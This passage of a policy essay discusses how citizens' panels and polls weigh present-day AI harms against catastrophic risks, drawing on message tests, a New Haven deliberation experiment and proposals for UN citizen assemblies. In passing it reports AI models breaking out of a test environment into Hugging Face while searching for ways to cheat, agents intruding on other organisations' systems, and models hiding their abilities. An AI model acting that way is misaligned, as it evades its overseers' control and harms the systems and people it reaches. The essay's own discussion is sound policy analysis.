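Participants' reservations were about government and foreign rivals. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

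### Which messages people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about different risks against one another. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to make chance a minor problem.

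Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The result fits the polls in which Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. It does not mean that people ignore very large risks, because weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk too.

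Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can also lower the whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, where one message read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children are the topics most able to mobilise people, for example to sign a petition or contact a representative. But participants only chose between messages, and finding a message compelling doesn't mean they would act on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

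The team offers three reasons why messages about extinction test badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with something unlike anything they have experienced. The third may have become less true since the test. Nine months later there was a real incident to cite, the break-in, and the reactions in Engagious' second round suggest that it helped. A new message test that included it could measure how much.

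These results weigh against the distraction hypothesis. People were much more concerned about jobs than extinction when comparing the two, so hearing about extinction seems unlikely to make most of them less concerned about jobs. Organisers might worry more that familiar problems will leave little room for catastrophic ones. The hypothesis could still hold for governments, because ministers listen to scientists and company heads as well as voters.

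Trippenbach and colleagues, like Engagious, wanted to find out how to win support for limits on AI. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and they hope that everyday concerns will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. A campaign with that aim can reasonably open with jobs. A panel's organisers have a different task, and they may unintentionally steer members if they copy the campaign's order.

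### An experiment on order, from before AI was an issue

Nobody appears to have randomised the order of AI risks in a deliberation. The closest experiment took place in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002, when 133 area residents spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of the property tax from new businesses.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes how the organisers divided the residents into 16 small groups and drew lots to decide which issue each group would discuss first. On Saturday, half the groups discussed the airport in the morning and taxes in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. On Sunday morning, everyone discussed both issues again. Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the weekend, on paper after the first session, and again at the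 end.

The results below are for one question about taxes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean that participants preferred sharing revenue, either voluntarily or with state incentives, to leaving each town in control of its own.

| | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed taxes first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |

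Halfway through, the half of the panel that had discussed taxes favoured sharing them, while the other half still leaned towards local control. By the end, the two halves held almost the same view. The result of a vote at lunchtime on Saturday would have depended heavily on which subject each group had drawn.

The order of discussion made no clear difference to opinions on the airport. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Deliberation seems to change opinions more when the subject is unfamiliar. If so, the timing of a session on loss of control should matter more than that of a session on job losses, which most people have already thought about.

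The comparison is limited because extinction might make a biased loan decision look trivial, whereas neither an airport nor a tax makes the other look trivial. The participants also gave their views on each issue separately and never had to say which their towns should deal with first.

### What this means for a panel's timetable

The clearest lesson from New Haven is that a panel should hear about every concern on its list before shortening the list. In the Swiss assembly, members had already narrowed their concerns by the third day, so a talk on loss of control that day would have come too late.

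A joint session at the end, where members return to both kinds of risk, also seems worthwhile. It may have brought the two halves together in New Haven, although the afternoon session could have done so without it. The London panel held a similar review on its last morning, but members had little time left to rethink.

Organisers could also split their panel as New Haven did, with half the members starting on present-day harms and half on catastrophic risks. Everyone would still hear about both, so the test would require little more than an extra questionnaire at the halfway point. The questionnaire should cover the importance, likelihood and impact of both kinds of risk, because one rating might fall without the others changing.

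A 40-member panel split in half would have only 20 people in each group. If answers varied as much as they did in New Haven, even a difference as large as the one over taxes would be barely distinguishable from chance, and a contrast effect like the one in Hoes and Gilardi's second study would almost certainly go undetected. Several panels would have to ask the same questions and combine their answers.

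## Joining the risks under accountability, oversight and concentration of power

Organisers who present biased decisions and loss of control as one problem don't have to decide which to schedule first. The United Nations did this in July 2026 at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva. Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, describes the meeting's central question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without "catastrophic harm". Few people would oppose that aim, but it is unclear from the question how unfairness and catastrophe are related.

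People who join the two kinds of risk usually have one of these connections in mind:

- **A common cause**, such as a few companies racing one another with little supervision.
- **A common remedy**, such as audits, incident reports or liability, which is a legal duty to pay for damage.
- **A causal path**, in which present-day harms make a catastrophe more likely.

Medicine has examples of all three kinds of connection. Smoking causes both bad breath and lung cancer. A hospital treats both broken legs and pneumonia, which have no common cause. An untreated infected cut can turn into blood poisoning. Arguments about AI often treat one kind of connection as evidence of another, which is like concluding that broken legs lead to pneumonia because the same hospital treats both.

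### Two research communities with overlapping problems

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made an early case for joining the risks in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They described two seemingly separate research communities, one studying immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other studying less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it was a mistake to see these issues as disconnected, because the many links between them give researchers in each community good reason to pay attention to the other's work.

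Opaque software illustrates how these risks are connected. A parole board that uses a software risk score may be unable to tell whether the score relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. Engineers may also be unable to tell what goal an advanced system has learned. A method for seeing inside such systems could help both the board and the engineers.

Two problems can share a research method and still differ in most other ways. Auditors can test the parole software without looking inside it, by comparing its scores with what thousands of people did after their release. They can't do this for a system that would misbehave only once it had the chance to escape, because there would be no earlier cases to compare. The argument is therefore a good reason for the two communities to read each other's papers, but a weaker reason to ask a panel one question about both.

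In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently, and that the distinction poorly described researchers' differing priorities. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, these differences concern timescale, the capabilities of AI, and deeper disagreements about values and facts.

Panel members can put bias first for different reasons. One may think dangerous AI is decades away. Another may think it is close but that nobody knows how to prevent it, and a third may believe we owe more to people who are suffering now. News of the break-in at Hugging Face might change the first member's mind, but it gives the other two little reason to change theirs.

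### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for people to work together without settling such disagreements. They borrowed it from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1995 how judges with different theories of justice can still agree on how to decide a case. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that people agree on a practice or policy but not on the reasons for it. In one of his examples, people can vote for the same law to protect endangered species whether they think we have duties to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

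Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. People who work on AI policy are divided, which makes it harder for them to cooperate.
2. They have a chance to influence policy now, but it may shrink as governments settle on how they see the problem.
3. They are unlikely to resolve their deeper disagreements in time.
4. They should therefore cooperate on particular policies that both sides want, each for its own reasons.

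The second step makes the argument urgent. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) stresses this step in particular, warning that the choice of policy tools and the public's attention could become "locked in" along with how people frame the problem.

Mandatory incident reporting looks like an ideal way to join the two kinds of risk. One supporter wants reports of hiring software that rejects older applicants, and another wants reports of models that break out of their tests. Similarly, some people in Engagious' focus groups who were not worried about catastrophe agreed with those who were in wanting a "kill switch".

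The supporters' differing reasons become a problem when legislators have to define a reportable incident, because those reasons favor different definitions. California's SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so the requirement doesn't help the supporter who cared about hiring software. Sunstein's judges did not face quite this problem, because they had a particular case to decide.

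Sunstein also described the reverse, where people agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Everyone may favour free speech but disagree about whether it protects a particular protest. Agreement that "AI companies must be accountable" looks more like this than like the agreement about endangered species. The two kinds of agreement are easy to confuse because both leave some disagreement unresolved.

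Stix and Maas warned that an agreement with sloppy wording, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", may not reflect any convergence on policy and may only add to the many AI principles that have little effect. They also described their proposal as a stopgap for when action is urgent and agreement on theory is not close. They acknowledge that someone who doesn't think AI policy is urgent has less reason to set the theory aside.

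Their proposal was also meant for policy specialists, who usually know what they disagree about, while members of a panel may not. Twelve people can endorse a global governing body, as the People's Panel on AI did, without discovering that half want it to deal with weapons and half with unfair algorithms. Organisers could find out by asking each member to write privately, next to each recommendation, which harm it should prevent. If the answers differed, the panel would know it had an incompletely theorised agreement and could check whether the wording served both purposes.

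### From present-day harm to catastrophe

If present-day harms can lead to a catastrophe, the two kinds of risk are connected by more than a shared remedy. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI need not be superhuman to contribute to human extinction or an irreversible collapse. The paper takes the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be able to end civilisation by itself, but it makes that outcome more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them towards using nuclear or biological weapons.

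These are three of the paths they describe:

- **Misinformation.** Recommendation software spreads false claims about health. People lose trust in the authorities and refuse vaccines or masks, so a dangerous pandemic is harder to stop.
- **An arms race.** Rival states compete over AI, cut corners on safety and neglect other dangers. Tension between them makes a nuclear first strike more likely.
- **Surveillance.** Governments adopt AI surveillance faster than they build legal safeguards, until a repressive regime becomes too strong for anyone to remove. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies out, because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

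Each step is plausible, and some had already happened by 2022, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much any path adds to the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misinformation raises the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century from 0.10% to 0.12%. A campaigner could truthfully say that misinformation increases the danger by a fifth, and a critic could truthfully reply that it adds 0.02 percentage points and that better security in virus laboratories might reduce the danger by more. A panel would need at least rough estimates of these numbers before treating a campaign against misinformation as a way to prevent extinction.

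Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can be extremely valuable. This is true if extinction is as bad as they assume, but the same argument supports improving laboratories just as much, so it doesn't help in deciding where to start. They also chose not to assess the benefits of AI, which might help scientists develop vaccines faster. AI could therefore make pandemics less dangerous on balance even if the paths to harm they describe exist.

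Their map also has no separate path for some familiar harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. Its seven kinds of connection are an AI arms race, great-power war, malicious use, carbon emissions from training, surveillance, corporate lobbying, and changes in collective behaviour caused by online information. An organiser who cited the paper to show that all present-day harms lead to catastrophe would be overstating its findings.

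Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, covers more of them. Her list of social risks includes discrimination, displacement of workers, manipulation, misinformation, malicious use, leaks of personal data, surveillance and environmental damage. She contrasts two hypotheses about how an existential catastrophe could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, it is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further, possibly modest, shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

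This contrast partly explains why researchers disagree. In a 2023 interview, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his worries about existential risk were different from the ethical concerns raised by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms Gebru describes could be an early stage of an existential catastrophe.

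Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is bad in total. A slow collapse therefore falls outside his definition, but the choice of term would not make it any less harmful to the people living through it.

A more serious objection is that societies repair damage, so whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people fix them. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and people repair 20% of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 50. If institutions collapse at 100, the total never reaches that point. But if people repair only 8% a year, the same yearly damage pushes the total towards 125, and it passes 100 in the twentieth year.

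In this model, the most dangerous harms are those that slow repair. Misinformation is a good candidate, since people who can't agree on what has gone wrong will struggle to fix it. Job losses might qualify if they came so fast that governments ran out of tax revenue. One unfair loan decision wouldn't qualify, though millions of them might erode the trust banks and courts need to correct mistakes. The accumulative hypothesis therefore gives a panel reasons to prioritise some present-day harms over others, without treating them all as existential risks.

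Nobody knows where the threshold for collapse lies. Kasirzadeh suggests estimating it from historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring, but leaves the estimate to other work. Without a known threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a country that has not collapsed may be robust or may be a year away from collapse. Evidence about repair is easier to collect. For example, researchers could measure whether governments now correct faulty benefits systems faster or slower than they did ten years ago.

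The accumulative and decisive hypotheses can also both be true. A country could correct its benefits software quickly, keep its newspapers trustworthy and still lose control of a highly capable AI system. A panel that heard only about the accumulative hypothesis might think it had dealt with the risk of extinction by recommending better schools and stricter privacy law.

### Where each theme fits

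In a public exercise, participants rarely hear about risk factors or thresholds. They are more likely to meet a theme such as accountability or concentration of power. How well each one fits depends on the harm:

| Harm | Accountability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Good fit: someone built the software, someone bought it, and a court can award damages | Partial fit: one supplier's bias can follow an applicant from employer to employer, but small suppliers produce biased software too |
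| Job loss | Poor fit: an employer who replaces staff may have broken no rule | Good fit for who gets the profits, less so for whose job disappears |
| Misinformation | Partial fit: platforms are easy to identify, but many authors are not | Mixed: a few platforms spread it, but cheap AI lets almost anyone produce it |
| Loss of control | Good fit before release, poor fit after a disaster | Partial fit: few companies build the most capable systems, but an accident can happen in any of them |

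A panel could make a theme such as accountability fit better by changing the rules. The Swiss assembly's proposed levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses would make those providers answerable for damage that is now legal. But members would first have to decide that providers owe displaced workers something, which is a question of fairness that the theme of accountability does not settle.

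### Accountability, oversight and accidents

Accountability usually means that someone has to explain a decision and faces consequences if it was wrong. Oversight means that someone can check a system and correct it, preferably before it does damage. The two often appear together in lists of principles, and the high rank of governance in the 2023 wiki survey suggests that both are popular. The difference between them matters when a harm can't be undone, because holding someone accountable afterwards won't repair it, while oversight might have prevented it.

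Liability gives a company a reason to prevent damage, provided that the company can pay for it. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Its owners therefore have a financial reason to spend only about a tenth of what prevention would be worth to everyone else. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem. It hardly arises with a biased hiring tool, because a large company can easily compensate the victims, but no one could sue after human extinction.

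Accidents also raise the question of whether anyone was at fault. In many legal systems, the victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. If a company followed the best practice of its time and a model still did something no engineer had foreseen, the victim might get nothing. Under strict liability, the company would pay anyway. People who say they want accountability may mean either rule, so a panel that endorses accountability without choosing between them leaves the choice to someone else.

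The break-in at Hugging Face shows why it matters how people describe an accident. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* (2026), Anirudh Dinesh argues that the incident was "a chain of poor human decisions", not a rogue AI escaping from its test environment. He wants people to treat AI as engineering rather than mythology.

Dinesh is right that people designed the test and its safeguards, and a panel should ask what they got wrong. But nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face, so the panel should also study the models, just as engineers who investigate a plane crash study the aircraft as well as the crew. A panel that looked only at human decisions might never ask why the models kept searching for ways to cheat. It might also assume that more careful staff would be enough next time, even though the next model could be better at finding flaws than the people checking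 its test environment.

Within this theme, oversight before release therefore matters most for loss of control. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) asks for human oversight to cover design and decisions made before release as well as the system in use. The same principle works for hiring software, which an employer can test on old applications before using it on new ones. But testers have to look for completely different problems in the two cases, and someone who is good at spotting unequal rejection rates may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

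### A few people deciding for everyone

Arguments about concentration of power are more often about what causes the risks. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) writes that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about AI in private meetings, without political accountability and with financial and political incentives to move fast. She quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Austin thinks most people would refuse that trade if they had a say.

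The reasoning applies to almost any risk, from job loss to the collapse of civilisation. The people who decide how fast to develop AI accept more danger than the public would, because they gain a great deal from speed while others bear much of the damage. Austin also cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards.

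These figures suggest that the public would go more slowly, but they don't show that spreading power more widely would reduce every harm. If concentrated power is a common cause of these harms, reducing it should reduce each of them. It would only partly reduce bias in software, because a small supplier that trains its product on one county's past decisions will still reproduce the prejudices in them. The effect on loss of control depends on whether many developers would be more careful than a few, and they might well be less careful if they had to compete harder.

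Power can also shift from companies to governments without becoming less concentrated. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen illustrate corporate power with the Australian government's 2021 proposal that platforms should pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before the companies and the government reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call for strong public regulation, but they also warn that governments could use AI to build a surveillance state. A panel worried about concentrated power would therefore have to say how much power governments should hold.

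They also say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be the world's 54th wealthiest country by GDP, based on its revenue of $183 billion in the year to April 2021. This comparison exaggerates the company's size, because revenue includes money that it passes on to suppliers, while GDP counts only the value added. The Australian dispute is better evidence of what such companies can do.

Some people also see concentrated power as a harm in itself. The Delphi experts, for example, rated it as a separate risk. An organiser who lists it among the risks and also makes it the theme of the whole discussion will push it up the ranking, since participants will have heard about it in connection with all the others.

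### A track for citizens

Most recent proposals for public forums rely on one of these themes. The 2026 Citizens' Track white paper, by Davies and three colleagues, uses three. In Connected by Data's summary, "alignment" means bringing AI models and policies closer to what different publics want. "Agency" means that people understand AI, make decisions about it locally and take part in global debate. "Accountability" covers public consent, community audits and "hard civic power".

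To a safety researcher, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. A perfectly obedient model could be aligned in this sense and still serve only its owner. The white paper's definition includes this meaning and much more, such as whether a government's AI policy suits the people it affects. Readers from both sides can therefore approve of the word while thinking of different things.

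According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, the white paper draws on the PAVE Case Book, which collects more than 80 participatory exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants. It also builds on options for a global citizens' assembly that Connected by Data developed in 2024. The summary describes AI as at risk of being out of line with public interest, human rights, sustainable development and safety. It contains no single question for citizens and does not mention loss of control.

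The campaign leaned towards present-day harms when the UN's consultation asked respondents to pick up to four priorities from a list of themes for the Dialogue. Davies and his colleagues picked building people's capacity to deal with AI, its social and economic implications, making different systems of governance work together, and "transparency, accountability, and human oversight". They did not pick "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". As examples of sensitive issues, they named military AI, data sovereignty and algorithmic bias. Military AI could cause a catastrophe, but their examples did not include an AI system that nobody can stop.

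The campaign's expertise may explain this, since it works on public participation and others were sure to raise safety. Still, although the theme could cover every risk, it did not make them all equally prominent.

Another response to the consultation shows that the term "AI safety" can conceal the same disagreement. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international coalition on digital rights, asked the Dialogue to move "beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" in its approach to safety and to prioritise risks to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. Someone working to prevent biological weapons attacks could also support "AI safety" at the same meeting but want the opposite priorities.

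The campaign next plans to organise local discussions. Connected by Data (2026) hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next UN Dialogue, though at the end of July this work had no dedicated budget. In September, the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. This approach has a precedent in England, where teachers used a toolkit to discuss generative AI with more than 1,000 students over six weeks in 2025. Davies reports that the results led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The students drew on their own experience to stress the importance of their relationships with teachers.

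Loss of control is harder to discuss from experience, and Davies's consultation response emphasises "real-world lived experience" of AI. If the toolkit contains nothing on loss of control, most groups will probably not raise it. Hundreds of assemblies would then appear to agree that it is unimportant, when their silence would reflect a single decision about what to put in the materials. Adding a short, optional session on catastrophic risk, and choosing some groups at random to use it, would show how much difference the materials make.

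### Asking the world what AI is for

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore discusses two fears, an AI "slipping out of human hands" and sovereignty slipping away from governments. She argues that the fix for both is to give more people a say before anyone makes the important decisions, and that a much larger consultation could begin within months.

She would ask the public three questions: what they want AI to do for them, if anything; what it should never be allowed to do; and who should govern it, and by what principles. None of the questions mentions present-day harms or catastrophic risks. A participant could answer the second with "reject me for a job because of my age" or "copy itself to computers where nobody can delete it", but the answers would mostly reflect what people had already heard about.

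Landemore's process has three tiers:

1. AI models question people around the world and draft a short statement of what they want from AI and what it should never do.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and revise it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, lead to a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the text.

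The first tier would run on the platforms of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. This is an awkward place to start for anyone who thinks these companies' power is the main problem. Landemore recognises that AI models are not neutral and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 of them with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She would use several models instead of one, report the results by region so that disagreements stay visible, and let the later tiers correct the first.

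She is right that the same procedure, giving the public a say, addresses both fears, but the two fears may call for different policies. The public might decide to slow down development to avoid losing control, or to speed up their own country's development to avoid depending on another's.

### How fast frontier AI should advance

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a much narrower question for a global assembly, on the pace of frontier AI. Their argument uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after a hare.

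AI companies are the hunters, and a shared slowdown that makes AI safe is the stag. Suppose the shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of five companies, racing ahead is worth 3, and slowing down while any other company races is worth 0. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all four others will. If it thinks each of them is 95% likely to slow down, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will is 81%, so it slows down. If it thinks each is 90% likely to, the chance falls to 66%, so it races. These numbers are invented, but they show how a little doubt about the others can prevent a slowdown that every company wants.

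Governments face the same problem as companies. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so the race between countries becomes an excuse for the race between companies. Landemore and Tang want each side to be assured that the others are keeping to an agreed pace, which requires a way to verify this and a witness that all sides trust. They do not think a rival government can be reassured by evaluators who work by arrangement with the companies and use thresholds the companies set. The assembly they propose would represent the world's diversity and be independent of both companies and governments.

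Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the value of winning the race. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would race even if it completely trusted the others, and no witness could help. Landemore and Tang reject the higher value because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone", including the leader. People who think a catastrophe very unlikely will disagree. The members of the assembly would have to judge how likely a catastrophe is before they could choose a pace.

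The question is mainly about catastrophic risk, though the pace of development also affects jobs, since slower change gives workers more time to retrain. The question has little to do with the biased software that employers and governments already use, but the members would at least know what they were deciding.

### Setting the limits but not investigating the accident

In the August blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) divides the work by task instead of by type of risk. Xiyue argues that an assembly should say what society values and how much risk society will accept to get it. It should not diagnose a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and some details could be dangerous to share. It also should not manage an emergency, but it can decide in advance what officials may do in one and judge afterwards whether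 they kept within those limits.

The post's model for the first task is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while debating who should bear the cost. In a similar convention on AI, the main question for citizens would be how much risk is acceptable and for what purpose. That question is general enough to cover both present-day harms and catastrophic risk. A panel might accept one wrong benefits decision in 10,000 if people could appeal quickly, but demand a far lower chance of losing control of a power grid.

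Such limits are useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets them. It is easy to measure an error rate for benefits decisions, but not the chance that a new model will escape human control, and specialists' estimates of catastrophic risk have been far higher than those from forecasting tournaments. An assembly could set a limit of one in a million and leave officials with no way to apply it. For rare disasters, it might do better to decide what evidence a company must produce before release and who has to be convinced by it.

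Diagnosis and judgement are also not fully separate, because the way experts explain an incident affects what an assembly asks about it. If experts report that the Hugging Face break-in resulted from a chain of poor human decisions, an assembly will probably ask whether managers should lose their jobs, but it is more likely to ask whether anyone should build such models at all if experts report that the models pursued a harmful goal. Members don't have to investigate the incident, but they should hear from experts who disagree about it.

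Other proposals give citizens a role in writing the rules for AI models. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" because documents such as Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its model should behave, steer systems that affect many people. Such a document could include both a clause against unfair treatment and one against resisting shutdown. But it would govern only what a model is supposed to do, so citizens would still need other ways to deal with an employer who uses an obedient model to replace staff, or with a model that doesn't follow its constitution.

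Frazier returned to the subject in October in an interview with Tang, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. He introduces it by saying he thinks opinion polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge different proposals at different levels of government.

Organisers don't have to use a single theme. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing decision-makers by lottery, proposes parallel juries for safety, the economic transition, rights and justice, and globally shared resources. Each would hear evidence on its own subject, so no theme would have to cover them all. A further jury would receive a specific recommendation from each and resolve any conflicts. Its members would have to consider present-day harms and catastrophic risks together, without a shared theme to make the recommendations compatible.

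## Do shared themes hide tradeoffs?

The main objection to shared themes is that people can agree on one, such as "accountable AI", while disagreeing about which risk to reduce first and how much expense, loss of privacy or delay to accept in return. A panel can endorse such a theme without learning what its members are willing to give up, which a jury soon learns if it has to reconcile conflicting recommendations.

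Disagreement beneath a shared theme does little harm as long as everyone remembers it. It becomes a problem when an official or campaigner cites the agreement to support a choice that participants never considered. To show that a theme hid a tradeoff, a critic therefore has to identify a particular choice that the theme left open and that someone later treated as settled.

Opinion polls can leave a choice open in the same way. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. If eight in ten chose each of these, at least six in ten must have chosen both. Supporting both is consistent, but a senator with time for only one bill this year couldn't tell from these answers which goal the public would put first.

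### Ninety people who agree, and a budget that divides them

Suppose 90 members of a 100-person panel agree that AI companies should be accountable for the harm they cause. The organisers then ask each member to divide 100 points of a regulator's budget between two tasks: checking the software that decides on loans, jobs and benefits, and testing the most capable models for signs that people could lose control of them.

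| Participants | Points for checking decisions | Points for testing capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who back the theme | 80 | 20 |
| 35 who back the theme | 20 | 80 |
| 15 who back the theme | 50 | 50 |
| 10 who reject the theme | 50 | 50 |
| Average of all 100 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

Ninety people want accountability. Of those, 75 also want a budget that heavily favors one side, but they disagree about which side.

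Like the shared theme, the average hides the disagreement. It suggests that the panel wants a nearly even split, which only 25 people chose. An organiser who runs a budget exercise but publishes only the averages gains very little over publishing the theme alone.

The exercise also doesn't measure tradeoffs outside the budget. Two of the 35 people who gave 80 points to testing might disagree about the tests if they delayed a new cancer drug by a year.

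How much a hidden tradeoff matters depends on the policy. A conflict is real if no known version of the policy gives both sides most of what they want. It is partial if careful design can reduce it but not remove it, and avoidable if neither side has to give up much under some version.

### Releasing model weights

People who see concentrated power as the main problem have a good reason to want companies to publish their models' weights. Universities, small firms and poorer countries could then run and adapt the models without asking permission. People who worry about biological weapons see danger in the same freedom, because a user can strip out the safeguards and the company can't recall the copies.

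The volunteers in Project Save the World's AI Risk Inquiry could not settle this question, and the conflict they found is probably real, at least for the most capable models. A company can hold a model back until testers know what it can do, or let outside researchers study it on the company's computers. Both options reduce the danger, but neither makes the researchers independent of the company, which was the point of releasing the weights.

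Developers can avoid the conflict with a small model that sorts job applications, because publishing its weights lets anyone check it for bias and adds little to what a terrorist could do. So a panel that calls for "less concentrated power" still hasn't answered the hard question of how dangerous a model must be before its developer is barred from publishing it.

### Monitoring what people do with AI

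Companies can catch some misuse by monitoring how people use their models. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts to plan an attack. If an automatic filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, staff would have to read about 100,000 innocent conversations to find 90 dangerous ones.

If engineers cut the rate of false alarms to 0.01%, staff would read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find the same 90. Rules on who may read the conversations and how soon the company must delete them would further protect privacy. These measures would reduce the conflict with privacy but not remove it. Some conversations about health or marriage will still reach a reviewer, and people who know this may stop asking about these subjects.

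Monitoring also conflicts with releasing weights, because a company can't watch what people do with a model they run on their own computers. A panel could recommend releasing weights to spread power and monitoring to hold users accountable, without noticing that the release largely defeats the monitoring.

### Licensing developers

Under a licensing system, developers need approval before they release a model or, in stricter versions, before they train one. The general idea of oversight is popular. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports that 2,000 US adults very strongly favoured monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. This result didn't show whom people would trust with the job, so the researchers asked about that separately, offering six types of organisation.

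Critics usually object that licences protect large companies from competition. If the tests for a licence cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $2 million can't afford them. Governments could largely avoid this by charging fees in proportion to revenue, or by requiring licences only for the most capable models.

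But the second solution affects the two kinds of risk differently. If small suppliers are exempt, someone worried about loss of control gives up little, but someone worried about bias may lose most of what they wanted, because small suppliers sell hiring software too. A government could issue two kinds of licence with different tests, but it would then need two teams of inspectors and have to decide how large each should be. So the conflict over competition can mostly be avoided, but avoiding it brings back the budget question that the invented panel disagreed about.

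### Slowing frontier development

A slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, but would also delay whatever good those systems could do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently. By then, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a more moderate pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

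Some pollsters have asked voters about that tradeoff directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. This is better evidence than answers to a question that mentions no tradeoff. But it covers only one tradeoff, and voters may not much mind the United States being second.

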